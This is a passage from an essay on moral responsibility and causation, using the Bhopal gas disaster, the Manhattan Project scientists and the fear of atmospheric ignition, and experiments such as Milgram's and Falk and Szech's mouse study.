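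They asked how people pick out the cause of an event from the many conditions it needed. A fire needs oxygen, but we say that a dropped cigarette caused it, because oxygen is normally there. On their view, a cause is typically either something abnormal or a voluntary human act, and everything else is a background condition. A failure to act can count as abnormal if someone was supposed to act. If flowers die in a dry summer, the gardener's failure to water them is the cause, even though the neighbours did not water them either. By this standard, the switched-off refrigeration system was a cause of the disaster. It had been off for months, so a warm tank had become normal in one sense, but the plant was designed for a cold tank.

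Hart and Honoré also accepted that a later person's free act breaks the causal chain if that person meant to cause the harm. Kalelkar's saboteur does not meet this condition, because he wanted to ruin a batch of chemicals and did not intend the deaths. The ruined batch would be entirely his doing, but how much he would be to blame for the deaths depends on whether he knew what water does to a full tank of MIC.

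Even if a saboteur had meant to kill, the managers might still have been responsible. People sometimes have a duty to deny others the opportunity to do harm. In the 1948 English case Stansbie v. Troman, a decorator left his client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole from it. The court held the decorator liable, although the thief had acted freely, because theft was exactly what the decorator should have guarded against. Managers of a chemical plant could likewise be expected to guard against sabotage. According to History Today's *Clearing the Fog*, Arthur D. Little conceded in its own report that such acts are common in the industry and that hoses which fitted the tanks were readily available. A working scrubber also neutralises gas regardless of who let the water in.

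The sabotage claim would most help the workers who washed the pipes, whoever forgot the slip blind, and the supervisor who ordered the washing to continue. If the water came from a hose connected to the tank, nothing they did contributed to the deaths. The claim would help the managers much less, but one of them has tried to use it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India* reports that the lawyer for S. P. Choudhary, the former production manager, told an appeal court that the leak was sabotage and that the investigators who blamed the plant's design had acted in bad faith.

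### Where the but-for test breaks down

The British psychologist James Reason used Bhopal as a case study in *Human Error* (1990). He distinguished active failures, whose effects appear almost at once, from latent failures, which go unnoticed in a system until something triggers them. Active failures, such as washing a pipe without a slip blind, usually come from operators. Latent failures usually come from designers and managers, who may have moved to other jobs by the time anyone is hurt. At Bhopal the latent failures included the oversized stock of MIC, the staff cuts and the long-neglected safety devices. Reason thought blaming the last person to touch the equipment does little to prevent the next accident, because the latent failures remain.

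That is good advice for preventing accidents, but it does not settle who is responsible. Managers work under pressures that other people create, and one could trace the latent failures back from the plant manager to the head office, the pesticide market and the government's industrial policy. We first need a test to decide which of these failures caused the deaths.

The but-for test gives odd results when several things fail together. An example from *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) can show why. Two factories dump a pollutant into a river, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. If each dumps 10 kilograms, the fish would have lived if either factory had held back, so each factory's dumping is a but-for cause of their death. If each dumps 20 kilograms, both factories have behaved worse, but neither's dumping is a but-for cause, because the fish would have died even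 if one factory had held back.

Which of these cases Bhopal resembles depends on a disputed engineering question. Macleod thinks that a working flare could have greatly reduced the harm and possibly prevented it, and that working refrigeration might have given operators time to prevent the release. If any one working device would have prevented the deaths, each device's failure was a but-for cause of them. But according to History Today, Union Carbide says on its website that the safety systems could not have coped with so much gas even if they had been operational. Perhaps two or three devices would have been needed together, in which case no single failure was a but-for cause. Anyone who had neglected one device could then argue that the deaths would have happened anyway because another device had also failed.

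The American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a remedy in 1985, building on a suggestion by Hart and Honoré. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. One such set contains the river and one factory's 20 kilograms of waste, but not the other factory's waste. Together they were enough to kill the fish, and the river alone would not have killed them. That factory's dumping was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the other factory's.

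The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern put a similar idea into numbers in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A condition's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that condition. If a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one of her remaining votes decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If she wins 6 to 5, k is 0 and each of her voters has a degree of 1.

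Suppose for simplicity that a plant has a scrubber, a flare and a refrigeration system, that all three are off, and that a lethal amount of gas escapes. If any two of them could have contained the gas but no single one could, turning on the scrubber alone would have changed nothing. If the flare had also been on, the scrubber would have prevented the escape. Only one other device has to change for the scrubber to matter, so k is 1 and the degree of responsibility for leaving the scrubber off is 1/2. The table shows how the results change with the number of working devices needed.

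| Devices needed to hold the gas | Is each failure a but-for cause? | Is each failure a cause under NESS? | k | Degree of responsibility for each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Any two of the three | No | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | No | Yes | 2 | 1/3 |

The first row describes true redundancy, where each device is a complete backup for the others. Responsibility for each failure is greatest there, even though there were two other chances to stop the gas, because any one working device would have saved everybody. The three degrees in that row add up to 3, so they are not shares of a fixed total, and adding a fourth neglected backup would not lower anyone's figure.

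The company's statement, taken literally, suggests a fourth possibility. If all the devices together could not have held the gas, their failures did not cause the deaths under any of these tests, though they might still have increased the death toll. But that would hardly help the company, because someone decided to keep 40 tons of MIC in a tank that the safety systems could not protect. French and German plants, according to History Today, allowed at most half a ton.

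### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

The NESS test counts many things as causes. The people who had built huts beside the plant were a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for their own deaths. A curfew that the city imposed after the assassination of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi on 31 October 1984 may also count as a cause. Peterson writes that it kept many workers away for much of November and disrupted plans to use up the stored MIC. Nobody would blame the victims for living there, and few would blame the authorities for trying to stop a riot.

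Degrees of responsibility have the same limitation. On the washing account, the man with the hose has a degree of 1, since the water would not have entered the tank without him. But he stopped when he noticed a problem, reported it and resumed on orders. A manager who left the scrubber off might have a degree of only 1/2, although he had months to think about it and the authority to act.

Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given what he believed when he acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of the men knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

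Expected responsibility depends on a person's beliefs, which helps to explain how a plant can lose all its safeguards without anyone feeling reckless. For example, a manager might leave the scrubber off for a year when any one of three safety devices would be enough to prevent a disaster. If he thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of a runaway reaction in that time, and a 1 in 50 chance that the flare and the refrigeration would both be off when it happened, his expected responsibility is 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000. If he learns that both are already off, it rises fiftyfold to 1 in 100, although he has done nothing new. Three managers who each rely on the other two devices could all reason this way until nothing is working. A manager who avoids asking about the other devices shouldn't benefit from the lower figure, so for culpable ignorance the calculation should use the beliefs he ought to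 have had.

Even then, it leaves out factors relevant to blame. It gives the same number to a manager who switched the scrubber off to save money and to one who did so for an urgent repair. It also doesn't account for whose job it was to keep the scrubber running. The plant's bookkeeper, in much the same position as Tom, might have known from the invoices that nobody was buying coolant. He could have said something, but he had no duty to maintain the refrigeration system and probably didn't know what it was for.

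### Can responsibility vanish in a group?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He wrote that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the results of a government's decisions, because so many officials contribute to them. He was dissatisfied with two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone as a group. He preferred to judge each official by their own contribution and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused it.

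Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), look for a gap in responsibility, where a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. This can happen when every member lacks something that responsibility requires. At Bhopal, the man washing the pipes was under orders. The supervisor who gave the order came from operations rather than maintenance, and may not have known about the slip blind. A director in another city may not have known that the flare was out of service. If all these excuses are good, the company might be the only one left to blame. Broughton reports that Union Carbide accepted moral responsibility when it settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million, of which the families of the dead received an average of about $2,200 each.

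But some gaps appear only because the test for individual responsibility is too strict. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe American states where a condemned prisoner escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support him. Suppose both refuse, and DNA evidence later shows that he was innocent. If people are responsible only for what they could have prevented whatever anyone else did, neither the board nor the governor is responsible for his death, because neither could have saved him alone. The same test would clear everyone who neglected a safety device at Bhopal if no single device could have prevented the disaster.

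In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees count a person as responsible for an outcome if his act was a cause under the NESS test and he had another reasonable option that would have made him less likely to contribute. He need not have been able to prevent the outcome. The governor could have signed, and then the execution would have been the board's doing and not his. A manager at Bhopal could have had the scrubber repaired, and then its failure would not have been among the causes. On this view, being one of many contributors is not an excuse by itself. It is still possible that nobody is responsible, if nobody could have known of the danger or nobody had a reasonable alternative, but neither seems true of the people who ran the plant.

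Closing every responsibility gap may have drawbacks. Jiang and Naumov report a 2018 result by Braham and van Hees about committees that judge options by several criteria. Such committees can avoid gaps only if one member dictates the outcome or if responsibility is fragmented, with different people answering for different aspects of the result. If three managers vote on whether the scrubber, the flare and the refrigeration are adequate, and each objects to a different device, a majority approves each one and the plant keeps running, although all three managers think it unsafe. Responsibility at the Bhopal plant was fragmented in a similar way, although the plant was not a committee. One person might answer for the warm tank, another for the inoperative scrubber and a third for the siren, but the relatives of the dead want to know who answers for the deaths.

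*Higher-Order Responsibility* offers a partial reply. Even when nobody could have prevented a harm alone, someone may have been able to ensure that another person could. If a conference paper goes unreviewed because no reviewer was assigned, the reviewers are not responsible, but the chair who should have assigned one is. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a fixed number of people each act once, in order and knowing what the others have done, somebody is always responsible at some level. The operators at Bhopal did not know what everyone before them had done, so the proof does not strictly apply. The idea still applies, because senior managers decided how many people would work each shift and who would check the valves. If those decisions left nobody on duty able to stop a leak, the managers are responsible for that.

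### Charges, convictions and the people never tried

India's Central Bureau of Investigation filed charges at the end of 1987. The Hindi news report *भोपाल गैस त्रासदी में हजारों मौत* (पटेरिया, 2026) lists nine men among the accused, from Anderson and Keshub Mahindra, the chairman of Union Carbide India, down to a production assistant. The list doesn't include the men who washed the pipes or the officials who had approved the site.

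The original charge was culpable homicide not amounting to murder. Under the part of the Indian Penal Code the prosecution used, the accused must have known that his act was likely to cause death, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the evidence did not support this charge and allowed a trial only for causing death by negligence, according to The Quint's *42 Years After Bhopal Gas Tragedy, The Wait for Justice Continues*. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. A person can be negligent without realising that he is putting anyone in danger, which is why the maximum sentence was only two years.

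The reduced charge seems fair for a manager who had never thought about what a leak could do, but too lenient for one who knew that the safety devices were off, understood what MIC does to people and decided to take the risk. Many legal systems call this recklessness and punish it more severely than negligence. Neither manager, however, knew that people would die, whereas the Hamburg court found that Tesch did know.

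In June 2010 a magistrate in Bhopal, Mohan Tiwari, convicted seven surviving former officials of Union Carbide India, including Mahindra, and gave each the maximum sentence and a fine of about $2,100. All seven got bail at once and had leave to appeal. An eighth man, the assistant works manager, had died before the verdict. *Court Convicts Bhopal Managers*, a report in the trade magazine C&EN, quotes Tiwari as writing that the defendants "omitted to do what they were entrusted to do". He found that the company had stored too much MIC, had let maintenance and training deteriorate, and had failed to plan for a large leak. This is close to Hart and Honoré's point about the gardener, since the seven men were guilty of omissions that would not have been crimes in people with other jobs. Survivors' groups protested outside the court that the charge should have been far more serious.

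Anderson never stood trial. India failed to obtain his extradition, and he died in the United States in 2014. Union Carbide has not been tried either. In 2010 it said that a separate company had designed and run the plant and that Indian courts had no jurisdiction over Union Carbide. Tiwari noted that Union Carbide had controlled that company as its majority shareholder. Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide in 2001. According to a Hindi news report by चतुर्वेदी (2026), Dow appeared before the Bhopal court in 2023, after seven summonses, but only to contest the court's jurisdiction.

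By December 2026 only three of the seven convicted men were still alive, and none of them had gone to prison. Their appeals had been pending for 16 years. According to Amar Ujala's *भोपाल गैस त्रासदी* (2026), their lawyers had argued in the High Court that the charges never made each man's role clear, so none of them could defend himself properly. In November the High Court refused to have this objection heard separately and told the Bhopal court to try to finish the appeals within 30 days. Later that month, two of the three men applied to the Bhopal court for a separate hearing on the same point.

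## The Manhattan Project: when someone else would do the work

Bruno Tesch's plea that the SS would have managed without him did not save him, but many scientists on the Manhattan Project could have made a similar plea with better reason. The American government employed more than 100,000 people on this secret programme to build the first atomic bombs, and the work would have continued if almost any one of them had left. Philosophers call this replaceability, meaning that someone else would do the work if a given person did not. In August 1945 two of the bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, most of them civilians.

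### Leaving, objecting and staying

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist from Warsaw, worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* quotes him calling the idea of using his knowledge to make such a weapon "abhorrent". But he feared that Germany would build one first. He explained in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that he wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using his.

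In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally that was losing thousands of people every day in the war against Germany. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 essay, that he then had no further purpose at Los Alamos and asked to leave.

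The laboratory's intelligence chief responded with a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that the conversations reported in it were fabricated. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

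Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany stayed on. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some thought the project should stop but feared for their careers. He believed that most of the scientists had no scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He gave this account forty years later, and he had rejected his colleagues' choice to stay. He was gentler in an interview held by the National Security Archive, where he said that people had gradually gone from thinking they needed the bomb as a deterrent to thinking they needed it to finish the war quickly.

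Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade the American government to take up the idea of a bomb, stayed on the project, but in early July 1945 he drafted a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs at that stage of the war. According to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 59 people at the project's Chicago laboratory signed this version, but he never submitted it and rewrote it to win more support. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed the final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. In it Szilard conceded that the country might be forced to use the bombs if Japan still refused to surrender.

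Neither the president nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*. Szilard later recalled that he had not expected to change the government's mind. He wanted the scientists to put a moral objection on record. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he pointed out to colleagues at other sites that many people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, and argued that the project's scientists would have far less excuse for silence. The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its share of the work by then, so its staff could no longer have delayed the bomb much by resigning.

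J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, stayed and defended the work. He told his colleagues in November 1945 that they had built the bomb because a scientist cannot stop such a thing and believes it is good to find out how the world works. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) recalled an impression that the bomb might mark the end of great wars. Neither defence relies on the claim that others would have built the bomb anyway. Someone who thinks the bomb was a good thing can be proud of having built it without making that claim.

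### The argument from replaceability

Replaceability is an excuse for people who think that nobody should do the work. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If I refuse this job, someone else will do it.
2. That person will do it as well and as quickly as I would.
3. So the same people will die whether I take the job or refuse it.
4. Deaths count against taking a job only if taking it makes them more likely, more numerous or sooner.
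5. So these deaths give me no reason to refuse.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the supply of scientists, while premise 4 is a moral claim. Rotblat also joined because he thought someone else would build a bomb, but he meant that the Germans would build their own, and he expected his refusal to make matters worse. His reason depended on what the Germans were doing, and he dropped it when the facts changed, whereas nothing that happened in Germany could have refuted premise 1.

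Bernard Williams showed in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) that this argument, meant to excuse people for taking a job, can also imply that refusing it is wrong. He imagined George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the colleague replies that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George apparently has a duty to accept, because the world is safer with a reluctant chemist in the post.

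Williams thought George would be right to refuse. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what we fail to stop others from doing. George has also built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons. Williams found it absurd to expect him to set that conviction aside whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would produce the best result.

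William MacAskill took the opposite approach in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), arguing that people who want to do good should compare what happens if they take a job with what happens if the next candidate takes it. A charity that loses one recruit can often hire another who is nearly as good, whereas the next candidate for a job in finance would probably not give much of the salary away. MacAskill concluded that earning money in order to donate it could do more good than working for a charity, even in some morally controversial careers. His reasoning depends on a plentiful supply of able candidates. Where they are scarce, as nuclear physicists were in 1943, one more recruit may enlarge the project instead of taking another candidate's place.

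Jonathan Glover had examined the excuse in 1975, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He noted that somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so if the excuse works at all, it covers almost any crime. But Glover was a consequentialist and accepted premise 4. He thought people who use the excuse usually overlook some of the differences their actions make.

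One of these is what the scientist could do instead. If he cares about doing useful research and his competitors do not, he will probably use his freedom better than they would. Another is his influence on colleagues. A scientist who refuses on principle makes weapons work slightly less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and deliberately working slowly, as George might, means years of deceit, and Glover doubted that people can keep deceit confined to one part of their lives. Some effects, which Glover called spirals, also reinforce themselves, as when a few people sell a currency and others lose confidence in it.

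The secrecy at Los Alamos suppressed most of these effects. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not make anyone else reconsider, let alone start a spiral. He made more difference afterwards, when he moved into medical physics and helped set up the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons. But he met former Manhattan Project colleagues there, so people who had stayed on the project could join that work too.

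Glover admitted that side effects will not always justify refusing. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do no good by turning the job down. Many people would still want him to refuse, and would appeal to what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover was suspicious of this principle because other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in a wrong. He thought we confuse admiring the character of someone who refuses with judging that the refusal was right.

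That distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer all of Williams's case. The scientist who refuses may also think he has no right to help kill people, which is a claim about the victims more than about his own purity. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) makes a similar point about fairness. Glover had argued that a voter who stays at home isn't unfair to the others, because his absence gives them no extra work. The college's notes reply that people who care about fairness think it matters even when unfairness burdens nobody.

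### What one departure changes

Premise 2 is rarely quite true, and Glover warned against treating a small difference as no difference. He imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one plate, each has clearly robbed someone of a lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager would notice the loss of any single bean, but all the lunches are still gone. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one lunch.

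For example, a hypothetical weapons laboratory might have 1,000 equally productive scientists and two years of work left. Its total output is the sum of what each scientist produces, so losing a tenth of them cuts output by a tenth. Replacements start at once, need no training, and are 95 per cent as productive as the people they replace.

| Scientists who leave | Replacements | Delay to the project |
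|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 53 minutes |
| 1 | None | 17.5 hours |
| 100 | 100 | 3.7 days |
| 100 | 20, because no more can be found | 64 days |
| 100 | None | 81 days |

In the first row, the project loses a twentieth of one scientist's output, so it works at 99.995% of its old speed. Two years is 730 days, and 730 × (1/0.99995 − 1) is 0.0365 days, or 53 minutes. If 100 people leave and the project replaces them all, the total delay is about 100 times as long, so the average delay per person is about the same. In the fourth row, the supply of replacements runs out, and the average delay per person rises to over 15 hours, more than 17 times as long as when one person leaves and is replaced. A scientist may therefore be right that the project could replace him if he left alone, but badly wrong if he assumes it could also replace him and 99 colleagues.

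Even a 53-minute delay may matter when so many lives are at stake. Suppose that the bomb will kill 100,000 people if it is ready before the war ends, and that without the bomb the war is equally likely to end at any moment in the 200 days around the date it is ready. A delay of 53 minutes then has about a 1 in 5,500 chance of making the bomb too late, which saves 18 lives on average. But this figure leaves out the people who die because the war goes on for another 53 minutes, and in the summer of 1945 those deaths might have equalled or exceeded the lives saved. The calculation therefore shows that premise 3 can be far from true even when premise 2 is very nearly true, but it does not show whether the delay would save lives overall.

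The result also depends on the assumptions. In a real laboratory, losing one person who understands a crucial component could delay the work by weeks, while losing someone who has already finished their work would not delay it at all. Rotblat left less than seven months before the first test. If he had belonged to this invented project and a replacement had taken over, his departure would have delayed it by about a quarter of an hour.

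### Wrong as part of a set

Derek Parfit rejected premise 4. In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference to whether he dies, so if premise 4 were true, his death would count against neither, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

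He needed a rule for who belongs to the set, because otherwise it could include a man who was dancing in another city at the time. Under his rule, a group together harms someone only if it is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose that the invented project has 1,000 scientists, needs at least 900 of them to finish before the war ends, and cannot replace any who leave. Any 101 of them could then stop it by refusing together. Each of the 1,000 belongs to some such group, although none could stop the project alone.

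This rule runs into trouble if there are always more scientists willing to replace those who refuse. Any group that could have prevented the bomb must then include would-be replacements who have done nothing, and it seems odd to count them among those who together did the harm. The NESS test works better here because it depends on who actually did the work, not on who was ready to do it instead. Under the same test, each neglected safety device at Bhopal counted as a cause, even when repairing it alone would not have been enough to prevent the disaster.

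Parfit's principle also seems to imply that some acts are wrong even though they change nothing. In such cases, as Kagan (2011) describes them, the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, but it seems to make no difference whether any one person does. It is hard to tell an unemployed chemist that he must refuse the work and let his children go hungry when refusing will not save a single life. The principle might also imply that people very distantly connected to the bomb acted wrongly. Klosko points out that one citizen's taxes make no perceptible difference to a large national budget, yet American taxpayers together paid for the Manhattan Project.

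Parfit can answer this, since he says only that such an act *may* be wrong. In related cases, he requires each person to know what the group's acts will do and to believe that enough others will take part. The taxpayers don't meet this requirement, because they didn't know what their taxes were funding. A defender of the principle can also excuse George if he would slow the research down, because his taking the job would then leave people better off. The chemist with hungry children has a strong reason to take the job, although the deaths still count against it. Anyone who rejects the principle has to accept that 1,000 people could knowingly bring about a massacre together without any of them acting wrongly, provided that someone else would have done each person's part well enough.

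Kagan would rather keep premise 4 and count the chance that one person's act makes the difference, much as the calculation about the 53 minutes does. That works when nobody knows where the tipping point is, but not when a perfect replacement is certain, because then there is no chance of making a difference. A theory about sets of acts is needed only when replacement is certain, which was probably rare for nuclear physicists, who were hard to find, but must have been common for the typists and drivers at Los Alamos.

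### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Some of the same scientists had considered whether their first test might kill everyone on Earth. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took this "terrible possibility" to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's work in Chicago. In a Web of Stories interview, Teller recalled that Compton treated an early worry, apparently this one, as a main argument for setting up a separate laboratory.

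Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, found ignition extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski and others then did more thorough calculations. The best known is a 1946 report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that the air would lose. Most of the loss happens because electrons pick up energy from the nuclei and radiate it as light, which escapes because air is transparent. If the air loses more energy than fusion adds at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

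Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men deliberately chose assumptions that made the danger look worse. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains from fusion at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter. In an explanation reprinted in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains at the lowest point. That minimum occurred at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb then under consideration could make the air. For the atmosphere to burn, the report would have had to be wrong about both how much energy fusion adds and how much air a bomb could heat.

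The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but it left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and satisfactory experiments were lacking. Teller had told a colleague in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. A group led by Gregory Breit repeated the analysis in 1951 and reached essentially the same conclusion. In Batzel (1975), *LLL Comments on "The Ultimate Catastrophe"*, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory called such a reaction completely impossible.

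The story about Compton comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes it. Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved to be more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan and *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) both give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The review also mentions that Max Tegmark has since named the probability of losing control of an all-powerful AI the "Compton constant".

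Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability. He wrote in the 1970s that ignition was impossible, and in 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's better ones. The 1946 report partly supports him, because it gives a ratio of energies and no probability. But in March 1946 Bethe had called public concern about a chain reaction in the air or the sea "very well taken". Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much effort and lingering worry there had been. Bethe seems to have been right about the physics all along, but it is much less certain what Compton believed when he let the work continue.

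Compton's belief matters because what someone owes to the people he endangers depends partly on how much danger he thinks they are in. If he believed the figure in Buck's article, he was accepting a chance of nearly three in a million that about 2.3 billion people would die. That comes to almost 7,000 expected deaths (the number who would die multiplied by the probability), though theories of risk disagree about how much such a figure should count. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Germany had been out of the war for two months by the day of the test, so the remaining reasons to take any such risk were to end the war with Japan and to gain whatever advantage the Americans hoped for over the Soviet Union.

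Nobody could have asked 2.3 billion people for permission, least of all about a military secret. But a scientist who knew of the worry could have done several things for them, starting with reading the calculations. Compton said he would have stopped the project if the estimated risk had been too high, but if Bethe was right, he never saw the calculations that were supposed to produce that estimate. This would be a clear case of culpable ignorance, even though the answer turned out to be reassuring.

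He could also have made sure that someone accountable to the public knew of the danger. Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote about the episode in *The Doomsday Machine*, found no evidence that the scientists had ever raised it with civilian authorities. The German government apparently did hear of it. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Werner Heisenberg could not tell him for certain that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of ruling over a glowing star. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who feared that an underwater test might ignite the sea, warned Bethe that the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, which was also true of nearly everyone else the test might have killed.

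Bethe probably didn't need anyone's permission. He had done the calculation, had good reason to think there was no danger, and owed other people careful work and honesty about its gaps. Someone who really believed there was a three-in-a-million chance of disaster owed them more, and could not excuse himself by saying the test would have gone ahead without him. Another official might well have approved it in his place, but might not have known about the worry or told the president.

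## Experiments on shared and indirect harm

Many philosophers reject the excuse that a death would have happened anyway, but it seems to influence ordinary behaviour a great deal. Psychologists and economists have studied what people do when someone else carries out the harmful act, or when refusing to take part would probably change nothing. They have also asked observers how much blame people deserve in these cases.

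### Milgram's subsidiary task

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes how an experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up through 30 levels from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Fourteen of the 40 volunteers stopped before the maximum. The other 26 went all the way, although some volunteers sweated, trembled and stuttered as they obeyed.

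A later variation is closer to the position of someone like Tom. The volunteer only gave the word test, while a second man, also an actor, pressed the switches. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that 37 of 40 people continued to the highest level and excused themselves by saying that the man at the switch was responsible. Three people stopped, compared with 14 in the standard version.

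Besides changing who pressed the switch, this variation seated the volunteer beside someone who was calmly obeying, and that person's example may explain part of the difference. In another variation, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and 36 of 40 people joined them. Glover thought that a scientist who refuses weapons work might influence his colleagues, and this result suggests that such influence can be strong when colleagues see the refusal. McLeod reports in a teaching summary that many people who were refusing continued once the experimenter said he would take responsibility, and that almost nobody obeyed after being reminded that they were responsible for their own actions.

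Gina Perry, a psychologist who studied Milgram's recordings and files for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people to continue, and that many volunteers suspected the shocks were fake. In 2020 she and three colleagues reported that people who believed the other man was in pain were more likely to stop. Milgram's figures therefore probably exaggerate how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger. Suspicion is less of a problem for the comparison between the two versions, because volunteers could have been suspicious in either, but the comparison would mislead if those who only read out words found the set-up harder to believe.

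Jerry Burger partly repeated the standard version of Milgram's experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. He found that 70 per cent of people were ready to go further, somewhat fewer than in the original. This supports Milgram's finding about obedience, but Burger did not test the subsidiary task.

### Mice, money and markets

In *Morals and Markets*, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) gave people in Bonn a real choice between saving a mouse and receiving money. Those who decided alone could take €10, in which case the experimenters had a healthy young mouse gassed. Everyone had watched a video of mice dying this way. The mice were left over from animal research, and the laboratories would have killed them anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards. They therefore believed that taking the money would cause a mouse's death, when in fact refusing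 it saved a mouse that was already due to be killed.

Of the 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46 per cent) took the money. In a second version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72 per cent) accepted €10 or less at least once in ten rounds. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) describes a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, where a seller who refused could expect another to take the deal. About 76 per cent of sellers in that market did the same, and prices fell sharply. Lifehacker Australia quotes the researchers as saying that traders in the two-person market also had a less troubled conscience than people who decided alone.

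Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Breyer and Weimann (2014) replied in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that shoppers normally accept or refuse a fixed price, so the people deciding alone were the ones in a typical market. When they counted dead mice instead of willing sellers, the two-person market was hardly worse, with 47.7 per cent of the mice killed compared with 45.9 per cent when people decided alone. Their most damaging objection was that the two versions of the experiment differed in several ways at once, including the number of rounds.

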